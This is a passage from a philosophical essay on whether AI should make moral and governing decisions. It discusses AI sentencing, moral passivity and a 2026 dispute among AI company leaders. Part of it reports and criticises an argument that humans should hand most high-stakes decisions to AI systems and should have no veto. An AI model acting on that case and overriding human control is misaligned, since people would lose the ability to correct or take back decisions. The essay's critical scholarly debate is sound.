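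Susienka also objects that an AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, and claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That claim is too strong, since a doctor who recommends an operation rightly relies on what happened to earlier patients. The objection is more convincing for punishment, because a defendant deserves a sentence for what he did, not for his postcode or his parents' behaviour.

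One compromise is for an AI to propose the sentence and a judge to approve or change it. Susienka doubts that judges would often disagree with the AI, and gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Its makers didn't intend it to be used on its own, but it often has been. Susienka also quotes Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

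These are good reasons to distrust the compromise, but human courts often fail the same test. A judge with forty cases in a morning can give each defendant only a few minutes, and may not think about any of them that evening. If dignity requires somebody to bear the weight of a sentence, keeping machines out of the courtroom won't be enough to protect it.

Insisting on recognition could also leave some defendants wrongly imprisoned. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison 5 in every 100 defendants and an AI would wrongly imprison 2. Keeping the human judges puts three more innocent people in prison per hundred defendants, and it would be strange to tell them that their dignity required it. Susienka concedes that using AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that people whom the courts have treated unfairly might prefer it. Susienka proposes a right to a human decision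 in at least some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which. That right would be easier to defend against this objection if defendants could waive it, as many American defendants can waive a jury.

Susienka thinks that those who hand over such decisions also damage their own dignity. The argument draws on John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy needs every mature person to help form the values people live by. Dewey thought democracies start to break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility". A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence herself may start to wonder whether the law that requires it is just, but a program that applies the law won't. That is a strong reason to keep judges involved, and it would still hold if the program felt pity. But it doesn't show that a judge who relies on the program wrongs herself. Later defendants have the most to lose,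 because they face a law that nobody has reconsidered.

### From moral agents to moral patients

A moral patient is someone to whom others can do good or harm, and most adults are both patients and agents. Danaher (2019), in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, accepts that machines won't change this, but thinks people may use their agency less and less and increasingly have things done for them. In the film *Wall-E*, well-meaning robots look after people who have grown enormously fat and do nothing but eat and watch screens. Danaher treats this as satire and offers a more sober argument:

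1. Anything that suppresses people's moral agency threatens some of the basic values of our civilisation.
2. The way robotics and AI are developing gives us good reason to expect that they will suppress it.
3. So we have good reason to expect that they will threaten those values.

Danaher supports the first premise by pointing out that virtue ethicists think a good life consists in developing traits like courage and honesty, and that liberal states leave people alone because people can decide for themselves. Much moral progress has also come from recognising that people such as slaves and women have agency, which others had denied.

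The second premise is about the combined effect of several changes. Self-driving cars alone would do little damage, because a person who no longer has to watch the road can turn her attention to something else. But Danaher thinks machines will also take most people's jobs, much of the work of government, and private choices such as whom to date and how to keep fit. The example from government is the closest to bypassing. An official following a program's instruction to refuse somebody's benefits on suspicion of fraud still has to press the button. If she can't understand or challenge the reasons for it, Danaher says, she is little more than a "rubber stamp".

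Chan (2020), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that Danaher makes two assumptions. One is that AI will be friendly. Hostile machines would compete with people for resources, and people would either fight back, which takes plenty of moral agency, or die, which would be a far worse problem than passivity. This is true, but it does little to weaken Danaher's argument, which is interesting because it identifies something that could go wrong even with friendly AI.

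Chan also argues that Danaher assumes most people will rely too heavily on AI assistants in their private lives. Many people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine because they want to live their own lives, and Chan expects many of them to refuse, for the same reason, an assistant that ran everything. Chan admits that they might give in when actually offered one, but thinks Danaher needs to show that they would.

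The comparison isn't very reassuring. Nozick asks people to give up their whole lives at once, whereas an assistant will offer to answer one awkward message and then another, and each time it may be reasonable to accept. The official in the benefits office probably uses a program her employer chose, so her willpower makes no difference.

Even if Danaher is right, it is hard to say who wrongs whom. A man who lets an AI write his apology may wrong the friend who receives it, but he makes no noticeable difference to how much moral agency people exercise in general. Danaher's argument gives governments and companies a reason to leave people with decisions to make, but it doesn't show that Ana's bank wronged her.

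### The case for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) thinks people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, who was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

The main argument is that AIs could become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and quick enough to keep up with a rapidly changing world. Past societies made terrible moral mistakes, and it would be surprising if ours were the first not to. For example, most people have never considered the suffering of wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings. In the future, nearly all sentient beings may be digital, and humans might mistreat them on an enormous scale. An AI that preserved today's human values would preserve these mistakes too, so Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that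 think hard about moral questions and change their values when they find good reasons to.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future not organised around any moral view would have less than a tenth of that. He expects the second kind if humans stay in charge, which would mean losing more than 99 per cent of the possible value. Much of the case for urgency depends on these guesses, which would be very hard to check.

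He doesn't want to hand decisions over to today's AIs, and sets six conditions for handing them to future ones. There should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't hiding other aims. They should be good at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values, and stable enough to revise them only for good reasons. They should be vastly more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions, and they should already have done well with smaller decisions, such as those involved in running a company.

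It is hard to see how anyone could tell whether an AI was good enough at moral philosophy. A reader of Forethought's newsletter posted a critique of the essay that they had asked an AI to write. One of its points was that we would need to know the right answers to grade the AI's answers. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog agrees that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable and calls this the biggest part of the challenge. The original essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. That might show that AIs argue well, but people who argue well often reach opposite conclusions.

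Bentham's Bulldog thinks handing control to AIs might be a loss for the people who lost their say, but not a large one. We already let elected representatives decide most things for us, and we don't let children vote. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. And if billions of digital beings benefited for every human who lost a say, he thinks the benefit would easily outweigh the loss. On this view, the beings who would suffer if humans kept control have the strongest complaint. A deontologist could accept the numbers and still ask what entitles anyone to trade one person's say for another's welfare.

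The comparison with representatives is also weaker than it looks, because voters can remove their representatives. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handover should ideally be reversible too, through some legal process for taking back control. But he also opposes a human veto, which he compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. These positions are hard to reconcile, because he expects the AIs' most important advice to be the advice people most dislike. If so, people would try to take back control as soon as the AIs acted on it, and a power to reverse the handover would work much like a veto.

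The chess comparison also assumes that the game is Carlsen's. The grandmaster in the park was skilled, but the game was still the woman's when he moved her piece for her.

One reader objected that states and companies control AIs so completely that they can rewrite them, so whoever held that power after a handover would control every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs under such control presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader answered that a company could build virtuous AIs to encourage the handover and rewrite them afterwards. The essay proposes requiring AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, which would help unless the companies conspired. On Pettit's account of freedom, though, people would be at the mercy of those companies even if no company ever rewrote its AIs.

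A more sympathetic reader distinguished controlling society from controlling one's own life. The reader argued that most people already have almost no political power, and that they might have more day-to-day freedom under a benevolent emperor. This is a fair answer to Danaher, who worries about how much people do for themselves. It is less convincing as an answer to Pettit, because a kindly master's slave could also claim to have day-to-day freedom.

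### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies joined this disagreement. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees at the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

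Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared letting AI govern to autocracy, which he thinks efficiency can't justify. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports Amodei's complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products.

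Amodei's distinction works well for his own examples. Nobody has a claim to design cancer drugs badly, and it is hard to see how a driver could insist on putting pedestrians at greater risk than a machine would. But many moral decisions are both tasks and exercises of power over somebody. A program that decides a prison sentence, a benefits claim or Fabiana's dismissal completes a whole task, but it also determines what happens to a person who may want to contest the decision. If AI systems took over enough of these tasks, they would do much of the work of government.

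Amodei and Bentham's Bulldog also disagree about democracy. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that taking part in democracy is valuable only because it leads to better decisions. Amodei says that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. That position makes sense only if legitimacy and self-determination are worth something apart from their results.

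Other people in the industry seem to regard the question as already settled. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Dean Ball said that the industry expects machines to replace humans as the driving force behind society. He thinks people there agree that this is inevitable, but not that it is good. Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), adapted from the lecture, examines how people could keep control of their institutions. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI lab who expects a superintelligent AI to rule us all. He told Teslo that this wasn't the outcome he preferred, but that he couldn't see any other.

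If people let AIs take control only because they thought nobody could prevent it, they would be resigned to it, but they wouldn't have consented to it or delegated anything.

### Delegating a decision and having it taken away

It makes a difference to most of these arguments whether the person handed the decision over or lost it against their will.

| Argument | The person delegates willingly | The system overrides the person |
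|---|---|---|
| The person decided about deserves a moral agent's decision (Semler, Susienka) | Applies, unless that person waives the claim. | Applies in the same way. |
| Whoever should have decided has failed to do their part (Semler, Susienka) | Applies. | Doesn't apply, since they had no choice. |
| People become passive (Danaher) | Applies if they do it often enough. | Applies if it happens often enough. |
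| AIs will decide better (Bentham's Bulldog) | Supports delegation once the AIs meet his conditions. | Supports overriding only if better judgement also gives the AIs a right to decide. |
| The decision belonged to the person who lost it | Gives no complaint, since they gave it away. | Gives a clear complaint. |

Fabiana is in much the same position whether Camilla asks the AI for its decision or the company's owners impose it over Camilla's protests. But if the owners impose it, Camilla isn't to blame, and she may have a complaint of her own if the decision was hers to make.

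The handover that Bentham's Bulldog hopes for could begin as delegation but not remain so. One generation might agree to it after a long public debate, but their grandchildren would live under the AIs' decisions without having agreed to them and without a veto. Every generation inherits institutions it didn't choose, but it can usually change them. Ulysses's arrangement was also reversible, since he expected his crew to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens.

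The same distinction separates Ana's complaint from her brother's. If she decides to pay him and sets up a bank transfer, a computer sends the money, but she has made the decision, so he has no complaint. If she asks the system to decide whether her promise still binds her, he gets the same money but might fairly say that she owed him some thought of her own. In Pre-emption he can't make that complaint, because the bank paid him before she had finished thinking.
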